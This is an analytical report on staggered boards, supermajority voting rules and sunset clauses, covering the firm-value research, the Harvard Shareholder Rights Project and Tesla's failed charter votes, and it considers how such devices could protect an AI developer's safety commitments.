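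The study also examined 33 Massachusetts companies that the law did not affect because they already had staggered boards or share classes with unequal votes. A local boom should have lifted these companies as well, yet they gained nothing relative to their own controls. This is the most persuasive check in the study, although only ten of the 33 were technology companies, too few to rule out a modest boom in that industry.

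*Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited* (Cremers, Litov and Sepe, 2017) studied the same law. According to Daines and colleagues, it found that Massachusetts companies gained on average, but that the newly staggered ones did not gain more than the rest. If companies that already had staggered boards did equally well, the law is unlikely to explain the gains. Cremers and colleagues drew their controls from a database of larger companies and matched them on Q and total assets, while Daines and colleagues searched all listed companies and required controls to be in the same industry. The second method suits small technology companies better, but it is a concern that the central result depends on it.

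Daines and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding by Daines that investors in the affected companies reacted badly when the law passed. A 1998 study by L. Mick Swartz found no significant share-price reaction overall but a 16% fall at companies with no other takeover defences in their charters, according to *Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (Amihud, Schmid and Davidoff Solomon, 2018). Daines and colleagues suggest that investors needed years to learn what staggered boards were worth. That may be right, but it assumes that the law caused the later rise, which is the point in dispute.

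The companies were also small, with average assets that would have put them at about the 21st percentile of the large companies that most governance research covers. A leading AI developer resembles them in its youth and research spending, but is larger.

### Lower value, higher value or no difference

Cahill's complaint about Norton's board is the core of the entrenchment argument, which holds that directors who are hard to remove can manage carelessly, expand the company for their own prestige or refuse offers that shareholders would accept. The best-known evidence for it is *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (Bebchuk and Cohen, 2005), which compared large American companies with and without staggered boards between 1995 and 2002. After adjusting for other differences, it found a lower Q at companies with staggered boards. A 2003 draft of the paper put the typical shortfall at about 6% of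 market value, or $350 billion across companies with staggered boards in their charters. Amihud and colleagues give the published estimate as roughly 17%.

About a tenth of the staggered boards were established only in bylaws, according to the NBER's digest of *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (2005). Bebchuk and Cohen did not find the same loss of value at those companies. That supports the entrenchment argument, since a staggered board should do shareholders little harm if they can get around it.

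Bebchuk and Cohen also tried to show that staggered boards caused the low values. They found that companies that already had staggered boards in 1990 were worth less in 1995–2002 than companies without them, even after allowing for their value in 1990. A low share price in 1998 can't have caused a decision that a company made before 1990. But the test can't rule out that weak managers sought protection in the 1980s and remained weak throughout the 1990s.

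Cremers and colleagues followed the same companies over time, using records from 1978 to 2015 that included many companies that adopted staggered boards in the 1980s and many that dropped them in the 2000s. Comparing each company's Q before and after the change removes the effect of anything permanent about the company, including weak managers. The 2014 draft of *Staggered Boards and Firm Value, Revisited* (Cremers, Litov and Sepe), which covered the years to 2011, reported that Q rose by 3.7% when companies adopted a staggered board and fell by the same amount when they dropped it. The published abstract makes a weaker claim, reporting no harm on average and a gain at companies that innovate or depend heavily on relationships with customers, employees and partners.

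Klausner, a law professor at Stanford, argued in *Board Destaggering Over the Past 15 Years* (2018) that findings like these, which link dropping a staggered board to a loss of value, reflect a coincidence. Large companies dropped their staggered boards earlier and more often than small ones, just as investors stopped paying extra for large companies. Once he and Emiliano Catan controlled for size and timing, the link disappeared. He estimated that such studies implied a total loss of roughly $350 billion, the same sum that Bebchuk and Cohen had attributed to having staggered boards.

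Amihud and colleagues compared companies with each other and also followed them over time, using data on up to 2,961 companies from 1990 to 2013. In the comparison between companies, they used Bebchuk and Cohen's variables and found that companies with staggered boards were worth about 2.3% less. When they added ten more variables, including sales growth and profit margins, the gap shrank to 1.5% and was no longer statistically significant. Adding a count of other takeover defences reduced it to almost nothing. When they followed companies over time, they found a gain of 2.5 to 4% for the whole period but no significant effect in either half.

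In *Is the Staggered Board Debate Really Settled?*, Cremers, Sepe and Masconale (2019) objected that splitting the period discards evidence. Very few companies changed their boards between 1991 and 2002, so a before-and-after comparison has almost no changes to measure in those years. For the later period, they found a significant gain if the data began in 2000 or earlier, but none if it began in 2003, as in Amihud and colleagues' test.

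The objection has merit, because Amihud and colleagues' main estimate for 2003–2013 is compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.5% to a gain of about 5%, which falls well short of showing that staggered boards make no difference. But a gain that disappears when the data start three years later is weak support for a general policy.

### Why the same device gives different answers

Some of the disagreement arises because struggling companies are more likely to have staggered boards. In their 2014 draft, Cremers and colleagues found that companies with a low Q were more likely to adopt one. Amihud and colleagues found that staggered boards were more common at companies with slower sales growth, thinner profit margins and poor past share returns. Comparing different companies at the same point in time therefore mixes the troubles that led to a staggered board with any harm the board caused.

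Comparing a company with itself over time controls for its permanent features, but not for other changes that coincide with the change in board structure. For example, Klausner's large companies lost value in the same years that they returned to annual elections, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make the elections look responsible.

The poison pill complicates the comparison further. Almost any board can adopt one at will, so a company with no pill on record still has what lawyers call a shadow pill. Staggered boards became a strong defence only after the courts approved the pill in 1985, so a study that begins in 1978 mixes years before and after that change.

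The shadow pill also makes most other takeover defences nearly irrelevant, because a bidder has to win control of the board whether or not the company has them. Yet Amihud and colleagues found that Q was 2 to 3% lower for each such provision a company had, out of five that included supermajority rules for mergers and for charter amendments. Provisions that hardly affect takeovers are unlikely to cost shareholders that much. They are more probably a sign of managers who want protection, and a staggered board may be partly that too.

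If staggered boards raise a company's value by making directors hard to remove, those set in the charter should raise it more than those set in the bylaws, and the effect should have been larger after 1985 than before. The 2014 draft by Cremers and colleagues found neither difference. They read this as evidence against entrenchment, but the result is awkward for them too, because it also counts against any benefit that depends on directors being hard to remove.

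An average across all companies may be the wrong measure. Johnson, Karpoff and Yi (2021), in *The Lifecycle Effects of Corporate Takeover Defenses*, found that defences go with higher value at young companies and lower value at older ones. They attribute the reversal to inertia, since companies rarely remove a defence that has stopped being useful. Daines and colleagues found a similar split in a national sample. Staggered boards went with a Q about 11% higher at small companies less than six years old whose shares traded thinly, and about 3% lower at the others. These comparisons are between companies that chose their own defences, so other differences between the companies could explain the results, but they agree with the Massachusetts result.

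Daines and colleagues suggest that young companies could combine a staggered board with a sunset, a clause that ends the arrangement on a set date or after a set event. A sunset would suit a company whose investors will eventually be able to judge its research, but it suits a safety commitment less well, because the pressure to drop an expensive safeguard may grow as the company matures and its products earn more.

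### Promises to customers, employees and partners

Under the commitment argument, which economists also call the bonding hypothesis, shareholders themselves could gain from a board that is hard to replace. A carmaker, for example, might design an engine around a small company's sensor. Switching to another sensor would then be expensive, and a new owner of the small company could hurt the carmaker by raising the price or ending production. A carmaker that foresees this will demand a discount or choose another supplier. If the sensor company can show that nobody could take it over quickly, the carmaker can safely commit and pay more. Employees who spend years learning skills that are useful at only one company face a similar risk.

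*The bonding hypothesis of takeover defenses* (Johnson, Karpoff and Yi, 2015) tested the argument on newly listed companies. Companies with important business relationships to protect had more takeover defences, and those with more defences had longer-lasting relationships. Among companies with such relationships, those with more defences also had higher valuations and better subsequent operating performance.

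Johnson and colleagues also found that a company's defences benefited its large customers. Managers who wanted only to protect their jobs would have no reason to produce that result, so it is stronger evidence than the valuations. But the newly listed companies chose their defences, and a well-run company might attract loyal customers and adopt defences for unrelated reasons. The study also covers takeover defences in general, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from staggered boards.

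On the CLS Blue Sky Blog (*Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited*, 2016), Cremers and Sepe reported that they and Litov had found larger gains from staggered boards at companies with a big customer, a strategic alliance or highly productive employees. They found no larger gain at companies with many short-term institutional investors. They concluded that commitment explained their results better than relief from impatient shareholders did.

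Daines and colleagues put more weight on relief from market pressure. Which explanation is right matters for an AI developer's safety commitments. If staggered boards work by reassuring business partners, directors have a commercial reason to keep the promises those partners rely on. If they work by freeing managers from market pressure, managers may use that freedom for safety research, but they may also use it to build a larger model or pursue anything else they believe in.

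### Promises to the public

An AI developer's promise not to release a model without certain safeguards protects many people who will never buy anything from the company. A stranger's misuse of the model may harm them, and they have no contract to cancel. This weakens the commitment argument in two places.

The first is the reason for making the promise hard to break. The carmaker accepts a higher price or signs a longer contract in return for reassurance, and the sensor company's shareholders share in the gain. The public pays nothing extra for a durable safety commitment, so a company that considers only its own profits will protect such a commitment less than the public would want, and its shareholders may object to protecting it at all.

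The other weakness is that a staggered board keeps a new owner from quickly breaking the sensor company's promises but doesn't stop the existing directors from breaking them. Those directors have a reason to keep the promises, because the carmaker would otherwise take its next contract elsewhere. People outside an AI company have no comparable way to punish directors who weaken its safety policy. Norton's managers had raised fears for jobs and research to win political support, and a staggered board did not stop them from selling to another buyer.

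Some groups that can withdraw do care about safety. Researchers may join a developer because of its safety framework and leave if the company abandons it. Business customers may cancel if a model leaks their data or behaves unpredictably. But these groups' interests only partly overlap with the public's. A bank has good reason to insist on reliable software but little commercial reason to ask whether the same model could help someone design a pathogen. Employees probably represent the public better, though each one who resigns in protest leaves fewer people inside the company to object.

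The research on firm value can't show whether protecting a safety commitment is worthwhile, because Tobin's Q measures what a company is worth to investors. A safeguard that prevents harm to outsiders may lower Q and still be worth having. Daines and colleagues acknowledge that the Massachusetts law may have harmed people other than shareholders, and they did not try to measure its effect on society.

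The value studies are more useful as estimates of how much shareholders lose from a staggered board. The best available evidence suggests that shareholders of young, research-heavy companies lose nothing and may gain. For mature companies the loss is uncertain, and several estimates put it at only a few per cent. General evidence about firm value therefore gives shareholders of an AI developer a fairly weak reason to refuse a staggered board. They would have a stronger reason if they expected the directors to use their security to keep costly safeguards that shareholders wanted to drop.

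Whether directors would do that depends largely on who chooses them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the shareholders, elects most of Anthropic's directors, which may give people outside the company a substitute for the carmaker's threat to take its business elsewhere.

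## The campaign to end staggered boards, 2011–2014

Most of America's largest companies gave up their staggered boards while economists were still arguing over whether such boards reduce a company's value. The last big push came from the Shareholder Rights Project, a clinical programme at Harvard Law School that worked for institutional investors. Lucian Bebchuk, co-author of the best-known studies critical of staggered boards, directed it. The campaign persuaded about a hundred boards to give up a protection that shareholders could not legally remove on their own.

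### What the project asked for and what it got

*Towards the Declassification of S&P 500 Boards* (Bebchuk, Hirst and Rhee, 2013), the project's own account, lists eight clients. Seven were public pension funds, including those of Florida, North Carolina and Los Angeles County, and the eighth was a charity, the Nathan Cummings Foundation. Together they managed more than $400 billion, but they held only a small stake in any one company, so they needed other investors' votes.

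The project's proposals reached the ballot through Rule 14a-8, a federal rule that lets a shareholder put a proposal of up to 500 words on the ballot that the company sends out before its annual meeting. They asked the board to move to annual elections. The proposals were non-binding, or "precatory", because in Delaware only the board can start a charter amendment, so even a unanimous vote would have been only a request.

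Each proposal opened a negotiation. Some boards agreed to put their own binding amendment to shareholders, at that year's meeting or a later one. If a board refused, shareholders voted on the request, and if the board still did nothing, the project usually submitted another proposal the next year. The totals for both years come from the project's later report, *Toward Board Declassification in 100 S&P 500 and Fortune 500 Companies* (Bebchuk, Hirst and Rhee, 2014), except for the number of companies approached, which comes from its abstract.

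| Result | 2012 | 2012 and 2013 together |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that received a proposal | 89 | 122 |
| Companies that agreed to seek declassification | 48 | 100 |
| Non-binding proposals that won a majority | 38 of 40 | 58 of 61 |
| Average support for those that won, as a share of votes cast | 82% | 81% |
| Boards declassified | 42 | 81 |

The two defeats in 2012 were narrow, with 47.3% support at Kellogg and 49.7% at the truck maker PACCAR. The proposal passed at other companies, including Airgas, where it won 64% the year after Chancellor Chandler let the company keep its poison pill.

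Bebchuk, Hirst and Rhee (2014) reported in *75% of 2014 Engagements Have Already Produced Agreements to Declassify* that the project's clients sent proposals to 31 companies for 2014 and that 23 had agreed by March. The law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, which fought the campaign throughout, put the final tally at 129 companies approached and 102 boards declassified, in *Wachtell Lipton Discusses the Classified Board Duels* (2017), a memorandum on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

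The project sped up a decline already well under way. At the start of 1999, 303 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had staggered boards. By the start of 2012 the number had fallen to 126, a net drop of about 14 a year. Then 42 companies ended theirs in a single year. By July 2013, 89% of S&P 500 companies elected every director annually, up from 82% at the end of 2012, according to an article on Mondaq.

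### Why boards gave up a protection only they could remove

Directors with a staggered board in the charter could have ignored all of these votes, but most chose not to. By April 2013, 91 of the 121 companies approached had agreed to move to annual elections, as Bebchuk (2013) reported in *Wachtell Lipton Was Wrong About the Shareholder Rights Project*.

At a few companies, the staggered board was set out only in the bylaws, so the directors could end it without a shareholder vote. Bemis, Urban Outfitters and V.F. did so in 2012 after losing the non-binding shareholder vote. At all other companies, the board had to put a charter amendment to shareholders. Shareholders were generally willing to approve these amendments, but six of the 37 that reached a vote in 2012 failed because the companies' rules required approval from 80% of the outstanding shares.

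A board that resisted could predict the result of a vote fairly well before the meeting. BlackRock, Vanguard, American Funds and the California pension fund CalPERS all had written guidelines favouring annual elections. So did ISS and Glass Lewis, the two leading proxy advisers, which advise institutional investors on how to vote. BlackRock gave up its own staggered board in 2012 after a proposal from the Illinois State Board of Investment.

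Boards that ignored the result also risked opposition from ISS, whose policy was to recommend votes against directors who failed to act on a proposal that shareholders had approved. In 2012, approval generally meant a majority of the shares outstanding, or a majority of the votes cast in two years out of three. From 2014, a majority of the votes cast in a single year was enough. Staggered terms reduced this risk because only a third of the directors stood for election in any year, but those directors then faced the whole protest.

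Index funds probably made the pressure harder to wait out. A fund that tracks an index can't sell a company's shares because it dislikes how the company is run, so it can only vote or complain. Guernsey, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Classified Boards*, found that index funds and similar passive investors raised their holdings in the S&P 1500, a wider index, from 27% to over 60% of the shares. At companies outside the index, their holdings rose only from 14% to about 30%. From 2010 on, companies with more of these investors were less likely to have a staggered board. This correlation may not be causal, because large companies also drew more press attention and more shareholder proposals over the same years.

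Most directors were also giving up little by accepting annual elections. At a typical large company nobody runs against the board's candidates, so directors rarely lose their seats by standing every year instead of every third year. The board could still adopt a poison pill. Annual elections put directors at risk only when a bidder or an activist turns up, and many directors may have thought that unlikely.

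Bebchuk drew a stronger conclusion from the boards' consent, writing that Wachtell could hardly dismiss their judgment when it had argued for decades that directors could be trusted to judge a company's long-term interests when a bidder appeared. Nearly all the boards had recommended the change to shareholders, usually adding that they had weighed the arguments and thought it best for the company. This is a good reply to Wachtell, but the recommendations are weak evidence of what the directors believed, because a board that expects to lose by four to one on a change that does it little harm will tend to agree whatever it thinks of the merits.

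The campaign is a warning to AI developers that the board's veto protects a safety commitment in the charter only as long as the directors are willing to use it. Directors might hold out longer over safety than over their own terms of office, since more would be at stake. They would also face less pressure from shareholders if someone else elected them, as the Long-Term Benefit Trust does for most of Anthropic's board.

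### How long it takes to remove a staggered board

Companies usually phase in annual elections so that directors can finish their terms. Suppose a board has nine members in three classes, with terms ending in 2012, 2013 and 2014. Shareholders approve the amendment at the 2012 meeting, and the three directors elected then receive the last three-year terms.

| Annual meeting | Seats up for election | Length of the new terms |
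|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3 | Three years |
| 2013 | 3 | One year |
| 2014 | 6 | One year |
| 2015 | 9 | One year |

Phasing out the staggered board takes three years, or two if the amendment takes effect in time to give the 2012 class one-year terms. If shareholders pass only a non-binding request in 2012 and the board waits until 2013 to offer a binding amendment, the last three-year term ends in 2016, four years after the first vote.

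A challenger benefits sooner than that, but not immediately. One who appears just after the 2012 meeting gets a majority in 2014 whether or not the company is declassifying, but declassifying opens six seats at once that year, so a single victory is enough. A challenger who appears just after the 2013 meeting takes control in 2014 instead of 2015.

The project counted a board as declassified once shareholders had approved the binding amendment, so many of the 81 companies in its total for 2012 and 2013 must still have had directors serving out long terms.

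Abolishing a staggered board is hard to reverse. A company that wants its staggered board back needs a shareholder vote, so the investors who voted to abolish it would have to change their minds. An AI developer that wants a staggered board should therefore adopt one before it goes public.

### Objections to the campaign

Wachtell's partners called the project's work harmful to companies that focus on the long term. Bebchuk complained that they relied mainly on their experience of advising boards and offered little data. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb later raised the same concern on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, in *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Long Term Investors' Duty to Revive the Staggered Board* (2018). It argued that short-term traders and activists had captured the movement for better governance, and that long-term investors who wanted companies to plan ahead should start by bringing staggered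 boards back.

In December 2014, Daniel Gallagher, then a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor and former commissioner, made a sharper attack. They asked in the title of their paper whether Harvard had broken federal securities law. About a third of the words in the standard proposal described academic research (Securities Regulation Daily, 2014), and nearly all of that research was unfavourable to staggered boards. The proposal mentioned one study that linked staggered boards to higher takeover premiums, but played down this favourable result by adding that the same study also linked them to lower company values.

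Gallagher and Grundfest said this left out a much larger body of contrary work. Some of it criticised the statistical methods behind the negative findings, and some suggested that staggered boards helped certain kinds of company. Another federal rule, Rule 14a-9, forbids proxy materials that mislead by omission. They read the rule to mean that companies could refuse to print the proposal, the SEC could act against Harvard, and a court might even be able to undo past votes.

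Bebchuk had already set out the project's view of the research in his 2013 reply to Wachtell. He cited his own studies of company value and hostile bids, and other work linking staggered boards to worse acquisitions and to chief executives who kept their jobs despite poor results. Jonathan Macey, a Yale law professor, answered the legal charge in *Commissioner Gallagher's and Professor Grundfest's Wrongful Attack on the Shareholder Rights Project* (2015). He pointed out that more than a hundred companies had received the proposals and none had objected on this ground. He also thought it inconsistent to demand a balanced survey of the literature from shareholders but not from the companies opposing them. In comments reported by Securities Regulation Daily, he said Netflix's statement against the proposal was just as one-sided.

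Thirty-four law professors then called the allegations "meritless" in a joint statement published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2015). Seven of them taught at Harvard, which weakens the statement a little, but two were Grundfest's colleagues at Stanford, and the group said its members disagreed about staggered boards.

The legal claim looks weak. The complaint about the research is stronger, because the evidence on company value was more divided than the proposal suggested. But some of the best-known contrary work, including the 2014 draft by Cremers, Litov and Sepe, came out after the project had sent most of its proposals. A fuller summary would probably not have changed many votes, because most large investors had settled policies on the question. Macey noted that Gallagher and Grundfest themselves expected shareholders to vote the same way again.

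By then the campaign was over. The project changed its website to say it had finished its work the previous summer, according to *Harvard's shareholder advocate drops the mic*.

### Where staggered boards survive

The project predicted that fewer than 10% of S&P 500 companies would have staggered boards by the end of 2014. The share was still 12% in 2019–20, so the decline seems to have levelled off, with a few dozen companies keeping their staggered boards.

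There was no such decline outside the big indexes. Guernsey, Guo and colleagues (2024) built a record of almost every American public company from 1991 to 2020 for *Thirty Years of Change*. The usual commercial database covers only the S&P 1500, which accounts for less than a third of their observations. They trained a computer model to recognise a staggered board from the wording of a company's annual proxy statement. Its results matched the database in 97% of test cases. The researchers checked the mismatches by hand, along with every company whose status appeared to change.

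| Companies | Share with a staggered board, 1995–96 | Share with a staggered board, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| In the S&P 500 | 60% | 12% |
| Outside the S&P 1500 | 42% | 52% |

Staggered boards were also much more common at younger companies. Between 2011 and 2020, 73% of companies in their first two years on the market had one, compared with 33% of those that had been public for at least 16 years. Some companies dropped their staggered boards as they aged, but the older companies had also listed at a time when fewer companies started out with one. When Guernsey and colleagues controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap shrank from 40 percentage points to 17. Only about 12% of the companies with staggered boards in that decade removed them.

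Most newly listed companies have staggered boards and keep them for years. The law firm Cooley (2025) studied more than 225 companies that listed in the United States between 2017 and 2021. About 88% had a staggered board when they listed, and 80% of those still public had kept it, according to Governance Intelligence's *Almost nine in 10 companies chose classified boards at IPO, research shows* (2025). The study doesn't cover companies that listed in 2025 or 2026, but if they have followed the same pattern, an AI developer that listed with a staggered board would be doing what most new companies do.

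The pressures that worked on large companies are weaker at small ones, which fits the pattern. Index funds own less of a small company, fewer shareholders send it proposals, and its founders and early backers often hold enough votes to ignore other shareholders. An AI developer might also face less pressure when it first lists, but a very valuable one would probably join the main indexes quickly and then face the same pressure as other large companies.

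### Sunsets

A sunset is a compromise between keeping a staggered board permanently and never having one. If the charter ends staggered terms at, say, the seventh annual meeting after listing, nobody needs to campaign against them, and the directors can't keep them by doing nothing.

Proxy advisers have encouraged newly listed companies to put time limits on these defences. ISS's guidelines for 2025 recommended voting against directors of newly listed companies that had a staggered board or a supermajority rule for changing the charter or bylaws, but counted a sunset within seven years of listing in the company's favour. Glass Lewis was stricter about staggered boards. It considered a sunset of three to five years reasonable, and otherwise wanted shareholders to vote on the arrangement at the first annual meeting after listing. Both firms revise their guidelines every year. Many of the new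 companies in Cooley's study kept their staggered boards, so the threat of votes against directors probably doesn't worry them much.

A sunset can also depend on an event. When a private equity firm takes a company public, it often keeps special rights, such as a veto over charter amendments. These rights usually end once the firm's share of the votes falls below a set level, according to Freshfields' *Private Equity IPO Deal Terms Survey 2026* (2026). Events are less reliable than dates because the people who benefit from the arrangement may be able to delay the event. A private equity firm, for instance, decides when to sell its shares.

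Whether companies honour sunset clauses depends mostly on where they write them. A sunset date in the charter takes effect automatically. To postpone it, the board needs a charter amendment, which should be hard to pass at a company with many independent investors and much easier where the founders control the votes. A promise in a prospectus or board policy to "review" the staggered board after some years is much weaker. There is little systematic evidence on how often companies extend or abandon these clauses, but the low rate at which they remove staggered boards voluntarily suggests that a promise to reconsider is unreliable.

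How long the protection lasts also depends on the wording. If the sunset date starts a phase-in, the last three-year term may end two or three years later. If every seat is up for election at the meeting on that date, staggering adds no further delay in the final year, because a challenger who appears just after the previous annual meeting can win the whole board at the next one.

A fixed end date is a problem for a safety commitment because nobody knows in 2026 whether the danger will have passed by 2033. A charter could instead require the directors to hold a shareholder vote every few years on whether to renew the staggered board, with a simple majority enough to renew it. But the people the commitment protects would have no vote, and the shareholders who do might be the ones who wanted to weaken the commitment.

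## Tesla's two-thirds rule: majority votes that fell short

At six of the companies that tried to end their staggered boards in 2012, an amendment that the board itself had proposed failed because of a supermajority rule. Board-proposed amendments have failed at Tesla for the same reason several times. Tesla has a staggered board with three-year terms, and it needs the votes of two-thirds of all outstanding shares to shorten those terms, change certain bylaws, or end the two-thirds rule itself.

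### The votes from 2019 to 2026

Tesla's shareholders have mostly made non-binding requests, which pass with a simple majority of the votes, and several of these have passed. The board can propose a binding amendment, which takes effect if it reaches two-thirds, but every binding amendment on the subject has failed.

| Meeting | Proposal | Proposed by | Binding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Two-year terms; end the two-thirds rule | Board | Yes | Both fell short |
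| 2020 | End the two-thirds rule | Shareholder | No | Won a majority |
| 2021 | Two-year terms; end the two-thirds rule | Board | Yes | Both fell short |
| 2021 | One-year terms | Shareholder | No | Won a majority |
| 2022 | Two-year terms; end the two-thirds rule | Board | Yes | Both fell short, with over 97% of votes in favour |
| 2024 | One-year terms; end the two-thirds rule | Shareholders | No | Both won a majority |
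| 2025 | End the two-thirds rule | Board, without a recommendation | Yes | Fell short, with about 59% of votes in favour |
| 2025 | One-year terms | Shareholder | No | Won a narrow majority |
| 2025 | End the two-thirds rule | Shareholder | No | Lost |

The 2024 request to end the two-thirds rule won 54% support, according to a later proposal in a database kept by PRI, an investor network (*PRI's Proposal that Won 54% Support at 2024 Tesla Annual Meeting*).

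In 2022, Tesla's board recommended both amendments. Tesla (2022) reported 658.9 million votes for two-year terms and 2.4 million against, which is 99.6% in favour, excluding 5.2 million abstentions. Tesla had roughly 1.04 billion shares at the time, so the amendment needed about 690 million votes to reach two-thirds. It would have failed even if every shareholder who abstained or voted against it had supported it. Bloomberg's *Tesla Investors Fail to Back Pair of Company-Supported Proposals* (2022) opened by saying that investors had "voted against" the two changes, which is true only if unvoted shares are counted as votes against.

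At the same meeting, Ira Ehrenpreis was re-elected to the board for three years with 422 million votes for and 238 million against. Directors needed only a majority of the votes cast, so he won with far less support than the failed proposal to cut the term to two years had received.

Low turnout alone defeated the 2022 amendments, but by 2025 there was real opposition too. The board again put the repeal of the two-thirds rule to a binding vote, but this time it made no recommendation. About 59% of the votes for and against were in favour, according to Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) shareholders shoot selves in foot, approve Musk $1T payday (upd.)* (2025), a report openly hostile to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger* (Lambert, 2026) reports that holders of 73.6% of the shares took part and that supporters held only 39.4% of all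 shares. Even if Tesla had counted only votes cast, 59% would have missed a two-thirds threshold.

An almost identical request from another shareholder, which the board opposed, also went to a vote in 2025 and lost heavily. Electrek concluded that many voters follow the board's advice. Some may have thought the binding proposal on the same ballot made the request redundant, but that seems unlikely to explain a swing this large. A board can probably win many votes for an amendment by recommending it, which Tesla's board chose not to do.

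Before the 2026 meeting, Tesla's board said it would not bring back proposals to end the staggered board or the two-thirds rule. No shareholder proposal reached the ballot either. Tesla's campaign page, *Building a World of Amazing Abundance* (2026), argued that "continuity of leadership matters". On 3 December, shareholders re-elected Musk, chair Robyn Denholm and JB Straubel to terms running until 2029.

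### What turnout does to the threshold

A rule based on shares outstanding becomes harder to satisfy as fewer people vote. The share of the votes cast that a proposal needs is

required share of votes = threshold ÷ turnout

where both figures on the right are percentages of the shares outstanding. With a two-thirds threshold and 75% turnout, a proposal needs 66.7 ÷ 75, or 88.9%, of the votes. If turnout is below two-thirds, nothing can pass.

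The same numbers give the stake that can block a change by voting against it:

blocking stake = turnout − threshold

At 80% turnout, holders of just over 13.3% of the shares can stop an amendment that everyone else who votes supports.

| Turnout | Votes needed under a two-thirds rule | Stake that can block, if slightly exceeded | Votes needed if the rule were a majority of shares outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
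| 65% | Cannot pass | None needed | 76.9% |
| 70% | 95.2% | 3.3% | 71.4% |
| 75% | 88.9% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| 80% | 83.3% | 13.3% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 74.1% | 23.3% | 55.6% |
| 100% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

Tesla's turnout is near the bottom of this range. Toni Sacconaghi, a Bernstein analyst, put the highest turnout before 2024 at 63%, according to the news site Teslarati, and turnout was about 70.5% in that year's vote on moving to Texas. At the 2025 turnout of 73.6%, an amendment needed 90.6% of the votes, and holders of slightly more than 6.9% of the shares could have blocked it. Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2026) gives 3.95 billion shares outstanding in October 2026, so that stake would now be about 274 million shares.

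Musk owned roughly 15% of Tesla in November 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Tesla Shareholders Approve Elon Musk's Record $1 Tn Pay Package*. Blocking a two-thirds vote takes more than a third of the shares if every share is voted, but 15% is enough when turnout is below 81.7%, and turnout on these votes has not come close to that level. The pay package that shareholders approved that month could raise his stake to around 25%. He could then block an amendment at any turnout below 91.7%, and passing one over his opposition would take 88.9% of the shares he did not own.

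Musk doesn't seem to have used this power in 2022. He held about 15.6% of the shares, or some 160 million, and votes against two-year terms totaled only 2.4 million. In 2025, votes against repeal came to about 27% of outstanding shares. If Musk voted no, his shares made up more than half of those votes, but the published totals don't show how he voted.

A third of Tesla's shares can block repeal of the two-thirds rule, and shares that aren't voted count toward that third. In 2025, 26.4% of shares weren't voted, which was nearly four-fifths of what was needed to block repeal. Many of the shareholders who didn't vote may have had no view, or may not have known there was a vote.

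For an AI developer, a two-thirds rule like Tesla's would make a safety commitment harder to correct as well as harder to weaken. If the company's charter named a particular safety test and researchers later showed that the test missed a serious danger, the board and nearly every voting shareholder might agree to replace it, and the change could still fail because too few shares were voted to reach two-thirds.

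### How a stock exchange rule froze company charters

Most small investors hold their shares through a broker, in "street name". The broker asks them how to vote, and many never reply. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had long allowed its member brokers to vote those shares as they saw fit on matters it considered routine, and brokers usually voted with management. Until 2012, routine matters included governance changes that management supported, such as ending a staggered board.

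On 25 January 2012, the NYSE told brokers to immediately stop voting on such proposals without instructions. According to The National Law Review's *NYSE Acts to Further Limit Broker Votes on Specified Corporate Governance Proposals* (2012), the change covered every share that the exchange's member brokers held in street name, wherever the company was listed. It therefore applied to Tesla, which is listed on Nasdaq.

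Brokers can still vote uninstructed shares on routine business such as approving the auditor. Mondaq's *NYSE Implements New Restrictions on Broker Discretionary Voting* pointed out that this helps a company reach the quorum for its meeting. On a charter amendment, the same shares become "broker non-votes", which count as present at the meeting but not as votes in favour.

Scott Hirst, a law professor who had co-written the Shareholder Rights Project's reports, studied the consequences in a 2017 article, *Frozen Charters*. He found that the change had caused more than fifty charter amendments to fail at American public companies, despite board approval and overwhelming shareholder support. He estimated that hundreds more companies could no longer amend important parts of their charters.

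One of Hirst's examples is Phillips 66, the oil refiner whose staggered board Elliott later confronted. Hirst wrote that the company's board recommended an amendment to introduce annual elections and that more than 98% of the votes cast were in favour, but the amendment failed because it needed the approval of 80% of outstanding shares. Both directors and shareholders had tried to get rid of the staggered board, so its survival in 2025 was not evidence that either group wanted to keep it.

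Tesla's 2022 vote allows a rough check on Hirst's explanation. The amendment for two-year terms received 658.9 million votes in favour, about 32 million too few to pass, and there were 160.2 million broker non-votes. It would have passed if brokers had voted about a fifth of those shares in favour. Under the old practice, they would probably have voted nearly all of them that way.

The exchange had a decent reason for the change, since a broker who votes a silent client's shares with management isn't expressing the client's opinion, and the old system made it easier for boards to win votes of every kind. The trouble was that companies had chosen their voting thresholds under the old practice. When Tesla listed in 2010, broker votes could still help meet a two-thirds threshold. Two years later the same requirement in its charter was much harder to meet, without any decision by Tesla's board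 or shareholders. This is the clearest evidence that a rule meant to slow change can accidentally prevent it.

Tesla can now partly replace the broker votes it lost. In September 2026 the SEC cleared a programme that lets small investors give a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends, according to *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board* (Lambert, 2026). The instruction applies at every meeting until the investor cancels it. Investors can exclude contested director elections and major deals such as mergers, and can override the instruction on any proposal. They cannot give a standing instruction to vote against the board.

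If many people enrol in such a programme, turnout will rise, but the extra votes will all go to the board's side. An amendment the board supports could become easier to pass, and one that shareholders want against its advice would become harder. A supermajority rule would then restrain the directors less than everyone else, so it would protect a safety commitment poorly if the directors are the people most likely to weaken it.

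### Leaving Delaware for Texas

A company that can't amend its charter may be able to replace it by moving to another state. When a Delaware company converts into a Texas one, it adopts a new charter under Texas law. Under Delaware law, the board and holders of a majority of the outstanding shares must approve the conversion. Unless the old charter sets a higher requirement for conversions, its two-thirds rule for amendments may not apply.

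In November 2024, Vice Chancellor Fioravanti accepted this reasoning in the Nevada case described earlier, involving the advertising technology company The Trade Desk. He held that the charter's two-thirds requirement for amendments did not apply to the conversion, so the chief executive needed hardly any support from other shareholders.

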